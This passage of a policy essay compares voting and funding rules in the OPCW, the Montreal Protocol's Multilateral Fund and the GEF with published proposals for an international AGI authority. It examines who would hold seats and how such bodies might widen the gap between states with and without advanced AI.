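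Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its contributions for the two preceding years. The United States can therefore withhold most of a year's payment and keep its vote, while inspectors postpone trips to Syria. Russia lost an election for a seat on the Executive Council but remains subject to the same inspections. American arrears have disrupted the organisation's work more than Russia's absence from the Council has.

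Powerful members have also settled important matters outside the Council. In September 2013, when American air strikes seemed close, Russia and the United States negotiated the plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The Council adopted it about two weeks later. The speed was valuable, and the threat of force probably did more than any vote to bring Syria into the Convention, but the Council's other 39 members had little influence over the terms.

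### The Multilateral Fund and its two majorities

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet its targets but promised them little money. China and India stayed out. Their large populations were only beginning to buy refrigerators, so cuts elsewhere would have achieved much less if the two countries did not join.

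In London in 1990, governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, an unusually explicit link between a treaty's funding and the participation of particular countries. Both had joined by 1992.

The parties also recognised in Article 5 of the Protocol, which sets the duties of developing countries, that these countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised finance and technology. If a developing country has done everything practicable and still cannot comply because this help was inadequate, it can notify the Protocol's secretariat. The next meeting of the parties then has to decide what to do, and until it does, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country over the matter. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation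 Treaty also promises help, but a state without nuclear weapons that receives too little has no comparable excuse for refusing inspectors.

An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the Fund. Each group chooses its own members under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund*. The Committee tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, the rules published by the Ozone Secretariat require two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. With all fourteen voting, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so four members of either group can block a proposal that the other group unanimously supports. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the purpose is to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating.

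The parties adopted a similar rule for tightening the Protocol's targets. In 1987 a two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled gases, which gave the biggest consumers most of the power. The London amendment replaced the consumption requirement with one for a majority of each group.

By late 2015 the Fund had approved more than $3 billion of work, according to CCAC's *75th Meeting of The Executive Committee of The Multilateral Fund*. The Fund has paid to close factories, convert others, and train technicians and customs officers. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older chemicals, to the list of controlled substances. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment*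 (2026) finds that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and that the Fund has approved $174.5 million for national plans in 91 countries.

The voting rule was only part of the reason for this success. Chemical companies also developed affordable substitutes, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. But developing countries accepted binding targets, which many had resisted in 1987, once they could help decide how to spend the money.

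They have less influence over the total funding. Governments agree it every three years at a meeting of all the parties, and donors can refuse a larger sum. An expert panel put the need for 2027–29 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate and includes $335 million of unspent money from earlier years. The sum is also 28 per cent below the record $965 million for 2024–26 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The large carry-over suggests that some countries had been slow to spend earlier funding, so the lower sum does not necessarily mean that they will miss their targets.

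Much of the technical work also happens outside the Committee. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Multilateral Fund*, the Committee asks agencies to help countries, each in its own field of expertise. One agency, the UN's industrial development organisation, won approval for 43 projects in 22 countries at a single meeting in 2026, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. Members can reject a project, but a government with few engineers will struggle to design a better one.

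The Protocol has no inspectorate either, and relies on governments' own figures. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and by-product of chemical manufacturing, than countries report. In November the parties, which have equal votes, encouraged members to share measurements voluntarily and asked scientists for further analysis, but did not agree to find out who was responsible.

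### Counting countries and contributions

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. It began as a pilot scheme inside the World Bank, and its participants agreed in April 1992 to change its structure, according to the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*. Developing countries wanted every country to have an equal vote, as in the United Nations, while donors preferred the World Bank's system, in which countries that contribute more money generally get more votes.

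The 1994 compromise gave weight to both the number of countries and their contributions. The Council has 32 members, with 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It normally decides by consensus. In a formal vote, each member votes on behalf of all the countries it represents. A proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries, and its supporters must have provided 60 per cent of all contributions to date.

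The GEF has 186 member countries, according to Down To Earth's *The world has spent 35 years funding biodiversity*, so the first test requires 112. Rich donors cannot reach that number alone, and recipients cannot meet the second test without donors. Blocking a proposal under the first test takes 75 countries, but a handful of the largest donors can block one under the second, which counts contributions. In the Multilateral Fund, by contrast, small and large donors' votes count equally.

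Donors trusted this arrangement enough to keep paying. The GEF has provided more than $27 billion over three decades, according to its *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility towards ambitious ninth replenishment* (2026). It has also changed its rules more easily than the IAEA. The GEF notes that the current edition of the Instrument includes amendments from five GEF assemblies. Under the GEF's *Amendments to the Instrument*, a change needs consensus in the Assembly and then adoption by the agencies that run GEF projects and by the GEF's trustee, the World Bank. Unlike the enlargement of the IAEA Board, a GEF amendment does not have to wait for more than a hundred national parliaments, though a single determined objector can prevent consensus.

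As in the Multilateral Fund, donors negotiate the total separately, but GEF donors have also used those talks to change policy. In the 2002 funding round they asked for a system that would allocate grants partly by countries' performance, and the Council adopted one in 2005. Many developing countries disliked it, but they could hardly reject a condition attached to the next four years' money. The GEF reported that pledges for the latest four-year period had passed $4.5 billion by November 2026, compared with a budget of $5.33 billion for the previous one.

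### The same 35 states under four rules

To compare the rules, suppose the 35 states on the IAEA Board in September 2005 vote on the same contested proposal under each one. They divide as they did over Iran, except that the twelve that abstained now vote against, so the vote is 22 to 13. The Montreal Protocol classes 19 of these states as developing, including China, Singapore and South Korea. Seven of the 19 support the proposal and twelve oppose it. Of the 16 developed states, 15 support it and Russia opposes it.

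| Rule | Votes needed if all 35 vote | Who can block | Result at 22–13 | Result if the twelve abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, ordinary decision | 18 | 18 states | Passes | Passes |
| OPCW Council | 24 | 12 states | Fails | Fails |
| Multilateral Fund | 24, including 10 developing and 9 developed | 10 developing, 8 developed or any 12 states | Fails | Passes |
| GEF | 21, with 60% of contributions | 15 states, or donors of more than 40% of contributions | Passes | Passes |

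The proposal passes under the GEF's rule even though most of the developing states oppose it, because the 15 developed states that support it have given far more than 60 per cent of the 35 states' contributions. Developed states hold 16 of the 35 votes here but make up a much smaller share of the GEF's actual membership, so the same proposal would need the support of dozens of developing countries there.

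The Multilateral Fund's rule would let developing states block a proposal only if enough of them voted against it. In the IAEA Board's 2005 vote, eleven developing states abstained and one voted against. If they did the same under the Fund's rule, the proposal would win seven of the eight developing-state votes cast and pass easily. Under the OPCW's rule, they could block it by abstaining, without openly siding with the accused state, because a decision needs the support of two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting.

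If the IAEA replaced its simple majority with any of the other three rules, developing states would also lose the ability to pass an ordinary decision without any developed state, which they now have if all 19 agree. The 16 developed states could not pass a decision alone under any of the four rules. A double majority like the Multilateral Fund's would let ten developing states stop a referral they thought unfair. It would also let eight developed states stop the Board from criticising an attack on a safeguarded plant, even if every developing state wanted the Board to do so.

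## Who would govern an international AGI authority under current proposals

Plans for an international AGI authority tend to cover computer chips in more detail than voting. Several set a threshold for the computing power, or compute, that a company could use before inspectors got involved, but few specify which states would sit on the governing body.

In May 2023, three OpenAI founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an IAEA for superintelligence in a short post, "Governance of superintelligence". They suggested that projects above a threshold of capability or compute should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. They wanted the authority to concentrate on threats to human survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They did not discuss who would sit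 on its board or how the board would vote, so it is unclear whether they wanted to copy the IAEA's Board as well as its inspections.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security.

### Separate institutions or a certificate for each country

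Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work among four types of institution:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, in which governments would seek expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance
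- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give poorer societies access to advanced AI
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers the compute and models they need for safety work

The second of these is closest to the IAEA's inspectorate, and the third to its technical cooperation. The IAEA's Board oversees both kinds of work, so a state without a seat has little say over either. Separate institutions could have separate voting rules, and developing countries might control the distribution of AI even if they had less influence over safety standards. But powerful states could join the standards body and neglect the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues also note that AI systems useful for development may be useful for causing harm, so the Collaborative might be unable to share them widely.

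*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the supervision of companies to national governments. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation met international standards. Other states could then ban imports from uncertified countries of goods made with the help of AI.

An import ban makes the standards enforceable without international inspectors in every data centre, but it gives most of the enforcement power to countries with large markets. A company would take an American, Chinese or European ban seriously, but could probably ignore one from Laos. Equal votes on the standards would therefore not give members equal power to enforce them.

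### An agency backed by control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes two institutions that would support each other. The first is an International AI Agency, which would set standards for the most advanced AI, monitor compliance and promote access to the technology. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with their conduct. Later it could check remotely how they were using their chips, and eventually send inspectors to the largest data centres.

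The second is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the Agency had not found compliant. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of these chips and the machines that make them, so a small group of governments could enforce the rule. Belfield argues that a country could not avoid its effects for long by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years.

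The group with access to chips would be open to any country that adopted the required regulation, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty's class of weapon states is closed. Chip producers would have to follow the same standards, although it is hard to imagine the others cutting off the United States if it broke them.

Belfield does not set out seats or voting rules for the Agency. He thinks its members would probably be American allies and not China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to existing export controls, and fear of espionage. Most countries are neither American allies nor producers of advanced chips. They might have to meet standards they had no part in writing, though the Agency would also have a duty to share benefits.

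### A joint project led by Washington

Belfield is much more specific about power in another proposal, for a joint project by the United States, its allies and leading companies to train the most advanced AI. He considers three ways for members to make decisions: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution. He expects the American government to reject all three because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the United States would make the decisions after consulting the other members.

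The allies would still have some influence. They could negotiate terms before joining, object to later decisions and withdraw their money, researchers or chip-making equipment. In theory they could set up a rival project, although Belfield doubts that Asian allies would risk losing American military protection to do so. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries contributed at different levels and the United States benefited most.

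He compares this project only with a purely private one and a purely American one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness but last for feasibility. He rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. A country outside the alliance might not find a project run by several rich democracies much more legitimate than one run by a single country.

If the project succeeded, it could absorb other companies' and countries' efforts, and chip makers might eventually sell their best products only to the project. That would come close to a monopoly without a formal ban on competitors.

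In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis also propose banning advanced AI development everywhere except in a single international institution. Its members would impose the ban and share the benefits of the institution's work among themselves. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it considered it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

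A treaty can also impose a ban without creating a joint project. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and borrows from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The choice between these models matters because only the Chemical Weapons Convention puts every party under the same ban.

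### Votes for every state, but not equal votes

Only one of these designs has detailed voting rules for a worldwide membership. Christoph (2024) proposes it in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report prepared for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk. The organisation would sit under the United Nations, ban unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme and distribute the benefits.

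Every member would belong to a General Assembly, which would approve the budget, elect an Executive Council and decide major policies. Companies and civil society groups would also vote in the Assembly.

| Voters | Base votes | Additional votes |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: states with advanced AI | 100 each | According to technological contribution |
| Tier 2 states | 50 each | According to population |
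| Tier 3 states | 25 each | – |
| Companies and civil society | 200 in total | – |

Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all weighted votes, and procedural ones a simple majority.

The base votes are more favourable to AI-lacking states than they first appear. Suppose the organisation had 193 members, with ten states in Tier 1, 60 in Tier 2 and 123 in Tier 3. The Tier 1 states would have 1,000 of the 7,275 base votes, or 14 per cent. Tiers 2 and 3 would together have 6,075, more than the 4,850 needed for a critical decision.

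The additional votes could reverse this. If each of the ten leaders received another 214 votes and no other member received any, the ten would together hold just over a third of the total and could block every critical decision. The voting rules do not specify the number of additional votes or who assigns a country to a tier. These two choices would matter more than the base votes, and a state with advanced AI would have good reason to try to influence both.

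Christoph tries to prevent domination by limiting any member or coalition to 40 per cent of the voting power. But a group with 40 per cent could still block critical decisions, which takes only a third of the votes. The limit's effect also depends on what counts as a coalition. If the term covered any group of members voting the same way, no proposal could reach two-thirds, or even a simple majority.

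The Executive Council, which would handle enforcement, would include leading AI states, companies and rotating members from other regions. Christoph describes a Council that decides by qualified majority, without vetoes, but his section on emergencies refers to its "usual consensus requirement". Under a consensus rule, any member, including a company that had broken the rules, could stop the Council from acting.

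Council members would serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. If this limit applied to countries, the United States and China would have to leave after six years, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise of a leading role for major powers. If it applied only to the individuals who represent them, both countries could stay indefinitely, much as designated states do on the IAEA Board.

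In an emergency, the Council's chair and two deputies could order an AI system shut down or restrict compute worldwide. The full Council would review the decision within 48 hours. This would be fast enough to respond to a dangerous AI system, but three people could make a decision affecting every member before most members had any say.

The inspection rules make no exception for leading states. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every three months and others once a year, and 30 per cent of all inspections would be unannounced. Companies would have to report training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² calculations. Belfield cites an estimate that OpenAI used more than 200 times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the reporting rule would cover many systems well below the frontier.

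A serious violator could lose access to compute and face fines and restrictions on buying AI hardware. Christoph also relies on the UN Security Council to support action against states that refuse to comply. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could each veto that support. Enforcement might therefore be unequal even if inspections treated all states equally.

States lacking AI would receive technology, training and regional research centres through a Global Equity Fund. Development banks would provide 40 per cent of the money, and rich countries and companies would provide the rest. A separate fund would pay for administration and monitoring. Member states would contribute 70 per cent of that fund, based on their economic output and AI capacity. This arrangement is similar to the IAEA's separation of its regular budget from its technical cooperation fund, and developing countries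 would need to know whether donors could skip payments.

### A council of two and a limit for everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give far fewer states a say but ask more of the leaders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement would stop development of such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe.

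An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could later admit other states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. The Netherlands or Japan might qualify because of their role in chip production, but most AI-lacking states would be excluded.

The limits on training would apply to all members, including the two on the Council:

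- Nobody could train an AI system using more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would be free of both.

Owners would have to use a monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these chips. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption and informants. The United States and China could each make their own checks.

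The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that now needs 10²⁴ calculations could be matched with about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Unless governments slowed the research, they would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

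These duties are more equal than those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would give up its lead, and China would have to stop trying to overtake it. But existing AI systems could stay in use, including many trained with far more than 10²⁴ calculations. A country without such a system could not legally train one, so the agreement would still favour the states that were ahead when it took effect.

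The argument for binding every country is that a partial halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, and security and access to AI infrastructure would be further incentives. Countries that refused could face export controls and sanctions, and if these failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project.

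The case for a council of two rests on the power these countries already have and on the need to change the rules quickly. The first point is persuasive, because no agreement could work without both. The second is weaker, because with equal votes the Council could do nothing when the two disagreed, whereas a somewhat larger body with majority voting could still act. The need for speed is a reason to keep the Council small, but not to exclude every country that depends on others for AI.

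Council members could also change the compute limits after the agreement took effect, and the conditions for eventually lifting them might include a monitored international project to develop advanced AI. If the Council remained small, two governments could decide when everyone else's restrictions ended and who would build the first permitted system.

### Votes and duties side by side

The table compares the proposals that describe a particular authority or project. A dash means that the proposal leaves the question open.

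| Proposal | Who decides, and how | Who is inspected | Who may do frontier work | Who enforces | What AI-lacking states receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's agency | – | Projects above a threshold | Projects that meet safety standards | – | – |
| Trager and colleagues' organisation | It certifies countries; each state decides on its own trade bans | National regulation, not firms | Any country, but uncertified ones risk losing trade | States that restrict imports | Access to markets if certified |
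| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | No seats or voting rules; probably American allies | Companies and large data centres | Developers in compliant states | Chip-exporting states | Shared benefits, and chips if compliant |
| Belfield's allied project | The United States, after consulting allies and companies | The project, possibly by the agency | The project, perhaps eventually alone | Mainly the United States | Access if they take part |
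| Christoph's organisation | All members, by weighted vote; a smaller Council for enforcement | Facilities with enough compute | Authorised projects | The organisation, with UN Security Council support | Technology, training and money |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | The United States and China at first | Owners of large groups of chips | Nobody above 10²⁴ calculations | Members, through sanctions and other means | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

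The proposals closest to the IAEA in name leave seats and votes unspecified. This may be because they were written mainly to address whether anyone could inspect AI at all. But a government deciding whether to join would want to know who could change the standards or find it in breach, and the phrase "an IAEA for AI" does not specify this.

Voting power and equal duties also do not necessarily go together. Christoph gives states that lack AI a substantial formal vote, while Scher and colleagues give them almost no vote but impose the strictest limits on the countries with the most to lose. In Belfield's allied project, the leading state keeps both the deciding voice and the right to continue development.

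### What governments have set up

No government has agreed to join an authority with powers like these. Chesterman (2026) recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* that UN members at the 2024 Summit of the Future neither wanted an ambitious new institution nor had the money for one. The UN's advisory body on AI, where he had been principal researcher, found that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred had joined none.

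The General Assembly responded by creating two bodies open to much wider participation, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the resolution that established them among the UN's recent steps. The Panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Panel assesses evidence, much like the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, while the Dialogue gives all UN members a place to discuss policy.

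States without advanced AI therefore have the same right to speak in the Dialogue as the United States or China. They gain no power over AI development, because neither the Dialogue nor the Panel can license a project, inspect a data centre or penalise a country. The Panel may be more useful to them than another forum for discussion if it gives their governments technical advice they could not afford to produce themselves.

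The Security Council has legal power to do more, but few states that lack AI sit on it at any time. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Altman and Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (Associated Press, 2026). The briefing imposed no duties, and any permanent member could veto binding rules if the Council later considered them.

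The briefing also showed how much governments depend on companies for information about the technology. Chesterman argues that a few private firms make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how quickly to build it and when to release it. An authority made up only of states would need national laws, or direct powers over companies, to affect those choices.

Two days after the briefing, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned a further exchange by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

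States that lack AI are not part of this dialogue. It has the same two members as the council that Scher and colleagues propose, but it has no authority over other countries and has set no limits on AI development. It could still shape a later agreement, because other governments would struggle to reopen terms the two members had already settled, as South Africa found on the IAEA Board in 2006.

China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, alongside a plan for global AI governance. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published a 2025 report by Chinese and foreign contributors that supports a framework centred on the United Nations and equal opportunities for all countries to develop and use AI. The report also criticises technology blockades, which many developing countries dislike too because they fear losing access to chips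 and software.

This offer is more inclusive than a club of American allies, and it would suit China too, because China is the main target of the export controls. The organisation's rules for seats and votes would determine how much power states without AI gained.

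## How such an authority could fix the divide between states with and without advanced AI

Two countries already hold most of the world's capacity to build advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, an American research organisation, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the combined performance of the world's large clusters of AI chips, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth. Research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that nine of those 39 offer none of the chips AI normally needs.

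An international authority could prolong this divide by giving states with advanced AI legal privileges that would last until the law changed, even if other countries caught up technologically. Five features of the nuclear order could have this effect if an AGI authority copied them.

### Seats given for capability

If an AGI authority copied the rule that has kept most of the nuclear leaders of 1957 on the IAEA Board, its first reserved seats would go to the states that were ahead in AI when it opened. Those states would then help decide which states counted as ahead the following year. They could also use their votes on licences and safety standards to protect their own companies, which would help them stay ahead.

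The result of applying the IAEA formula (ten leaders, plus one state from each area that has none) depends on how the authority measures capability in AI. Three recent measures are available:

- the number of data centres in each country in 2025, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute
- the total power of each country's AI supercomputers, from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a Texas company's ranking of 746 clusters in Epoch AI's records, whose top ten appear in Combs (2025), in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*
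- the number of notable AI models that each country produced in 2025, also from Stanford HAI

The supercomputer ranking lists only ten countries. The model count covers six: the United States with 50 models, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom with one each. (Hong Kong also has one, counted here as China's.) The table uses the data-centre figures for the remaining places. An asterisk marks a state that would get a seat only because its area had no leader.

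| Area | By data centres | By supercomputer power | By notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | United States | Canada, United States |
| Latin America | Brazil* | Brazil* | Brazil* |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Finland, France, Germany, United Kingdom | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Russia* | Russia |
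| Africa | Probably South Africa* | Probably South Africa* | Probably South Africa* |
| Middle East and South Asia | India* | India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | India* |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Australia* | Australia |
| Far East | China, Japan | China, South Korea | China, South Korea |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 13 |

If South Africa took the African seat, the data-centre measure would produce the same thirteen states that the IAEA designated for 2025–26. The match is partly luck, but large economies tend to have both nuclear industries and data centres. Measuring supercomputer power would remove Canada, Japan and the Netherlands and add Finland, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Counting models would change only one seat, from Japan to South Korea.

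Every measure has flaws that a government could exploit. Stanford HAI warns that data-centre counts ignore size and computing capacity. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classifies cloud data centres by their best chip, but acknowledges that this method does not show how many chips each one has.

The supercomputer ranking puts the Emirates second, with 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity. Most of that capacity cannot exist yet, because Epoch AI's records include a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that is not due until 2030. A country could therefore win a seat by announcing a large project. American companies would also help operate the campus, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. Ranking by owner might give the Emirates' seat to another country.

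Counting notable models has the opposite problem, because fewer than ten countries are credited with any. Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand, and credits a country with a model if even one of its authors works there. Another Stanford HAI page lists 59 models for the United States and 35 for China in the same year. If the authority instead measured the computation used to train frontier models, it would struggle to find even a third leader. The United States and China account for nearly all of that computation, according to Poleg, who publishes charts based on Epoch AI's data.

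States without a reserved seat would wait even longer than they do at the IAEA. If the authority had 193 members, 13 reserved seats and 22 elected ones, each of the other states would serve a two-year term about once every sixteen years on average. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or more than tenfold every two years. A state could therefore miss many of the most important decisions before its first term.

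Reserved seats have a purpose, because the United States and China know more about advanced AI than other governments and no limit on its development would work without them. This justifies a seat for each of them, but not letting them choose who else qualifies. The authority could reserve a minority of seats for the states most capable in AI, have its staff assess capability every two years using a published measure, and let the whole membership elect the holders, much as the chemical weapons organisation does. A member that misused its position could then lose its seat.

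### A limit that starts behind the leaders

A compute limit could create a privileged class without naming any country, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date did. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations but let people keep using existing systems. Gomes explains that European Union law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company that already had such a model could keep selling it, while a newcomer would have to stop training at a tenth of that amount.

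The rules might also affect fairly modest national projects. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² calculations, which is in the range where Scher and colleagues would require approval. In June 2026, 21 national projects were training models from scratch below the frontier, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* by CNAS, an American security think tank. Some of them would probably need permission from a council on which their governments had no seat.

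Supporters of a limit could answer that existing systems are less dangerous than the more capable ones that would follow, and that no leading country would sign an agreement to delete its best AI. A limit would also stop the leaders from getting further ahead, so a country without advanced AI might be better off with one. These are good reasons to let existing systems run for some time, but they don't require the systems' owners to keep exclusive control for decades.

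The exemption could expire after, say, five years. The owner of a system above the limit would then have to offer it to all members on equal terms or retire it. Sharing would be possible because one AI system, unlike a warhead, can serve many countries at once. Letting countries use the system on the owner's computers would be safer than giving each a copy, because users can remove the safeguards from a copy. But those countries would then depend on the owner, unless the authority ran the system itself.

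### Penalties that a veto can stop

An AGI authority that sent violations to the Security Council would risk the same deadlock the IAEA has met over Iran, especially in cases against the countries it most needed to control. The five permanent members, each of which has a veto, account for 83 of the 89 entries in Stanford HAI's count of models by country for 2025. South Korea and Canada account for the other six.

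No voting rule can fully solve this problem. Neither the United States nor China would join a body that could authorise force against it, and an attempt to coerce either could start a war more destructive than the violation. A veto over military action is therefore a reasonable concession for having both countries in the agreement. A veto over milder penalties, such as a member losing its vote in the authority or its licence to sell AI services in other members' markets, is harder to defend.

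Those milder penalties could take effect thirty days after a finding unless three-quarters of the other members voted to stop them. The accused state would have no vote in its own case. But the same penalty would hurt some countries much more than others. A country that imports all its chips and AI services would suffer immediately if its suppliers cut it off, while the United States could rely mostly on its own companies.

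Other members would still have some leverage. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. Taiwan is unlikely to withhold chips from the United States, which it relies on for protection, so members could more credibly threaten an American company with the loss of foreign customers.

### Benefits that nobody has to fund

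An AGI authority that relied on voluntary contributions to help poorer countries, as the IAEA largely does, would have trouble delivering much because advanced AI is so expensive. The Carnegie Endowment puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is one of the more successful examples of rich countries keeping a promise, and its record three-year budget of $965 million equals about half a day of that spending.

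A fund of that size could pay for access to AI, but not for the means to build it. One argument for a smaller promise is that companies already have a commercial reason to provide access. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to an earlier Stanford report cited by Gomes. Poor countries may get useful AI faster from falling prices than from any treaty.

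Cheap access would still leave two gaps. Gomes argues that using a foreign company's model does not give a country the ability to train one or adapt it to its own laws and languages. Many people also lack the internet access needed to use such a model. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries and 37 per cent in Africa have internet access, compared with a world average of 67 per cent. An authority that distributed only computing time would mainly help countries that already had good networks and universities.

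A levy on computing clusters would be more reliable than donations. A levy of one per cent of the American companies' spending would raise $6.7 billion a year, more than the Global Environment Facility's latest complete four-year budget. A company that did not pay would lose its licence to train large models.

The Montreal Protocol protects developing countries that receive too little help. A similar rule for AI would be risky if it excused these countries from inspections, since an uninspected data centre could endanger other countries. Relief from fees and reporting costs would be safer.

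### Changes that need the leaders' consent

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so an AGI authority would need to change its rules much more often than the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have changed theirs. If every change needed American and Chinese consent, much as amendments to that treaty need the weapon states' consent, either country could agree to tighter limits on newcomers while refusing to discuss seats or exemptions.

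The states left out will probably not get an easy chance to renegotiate later. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, citing the two world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. A crisis caused by AI might also make frightened governments more willing to accept whatever terms the leading states offered.

The leading AI states have a fair reason for wanting control over amendments. They would be opening a very valuable industry to inspection, and without that control, other members could vote to change the terms afterward. Small countries might also want protection against a majority imposing new burdens on them.

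When IAEA members cannot agree on changes to the Board, the existing seats stay in place. As a compromise, an AGI authority's reserved seats and exemptions could instead expire after ten years unless separate majorities of states with and without advanced AI renewed them. Inspections and limits would continue either way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term covered privileges and obligations together, which weakened the non-weapon states' leverage. The leading AI states could still withdraw, so the others would probably renew some privileges, but they could ask for something in return.

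### Differences from nuclear weapons that widen the divide

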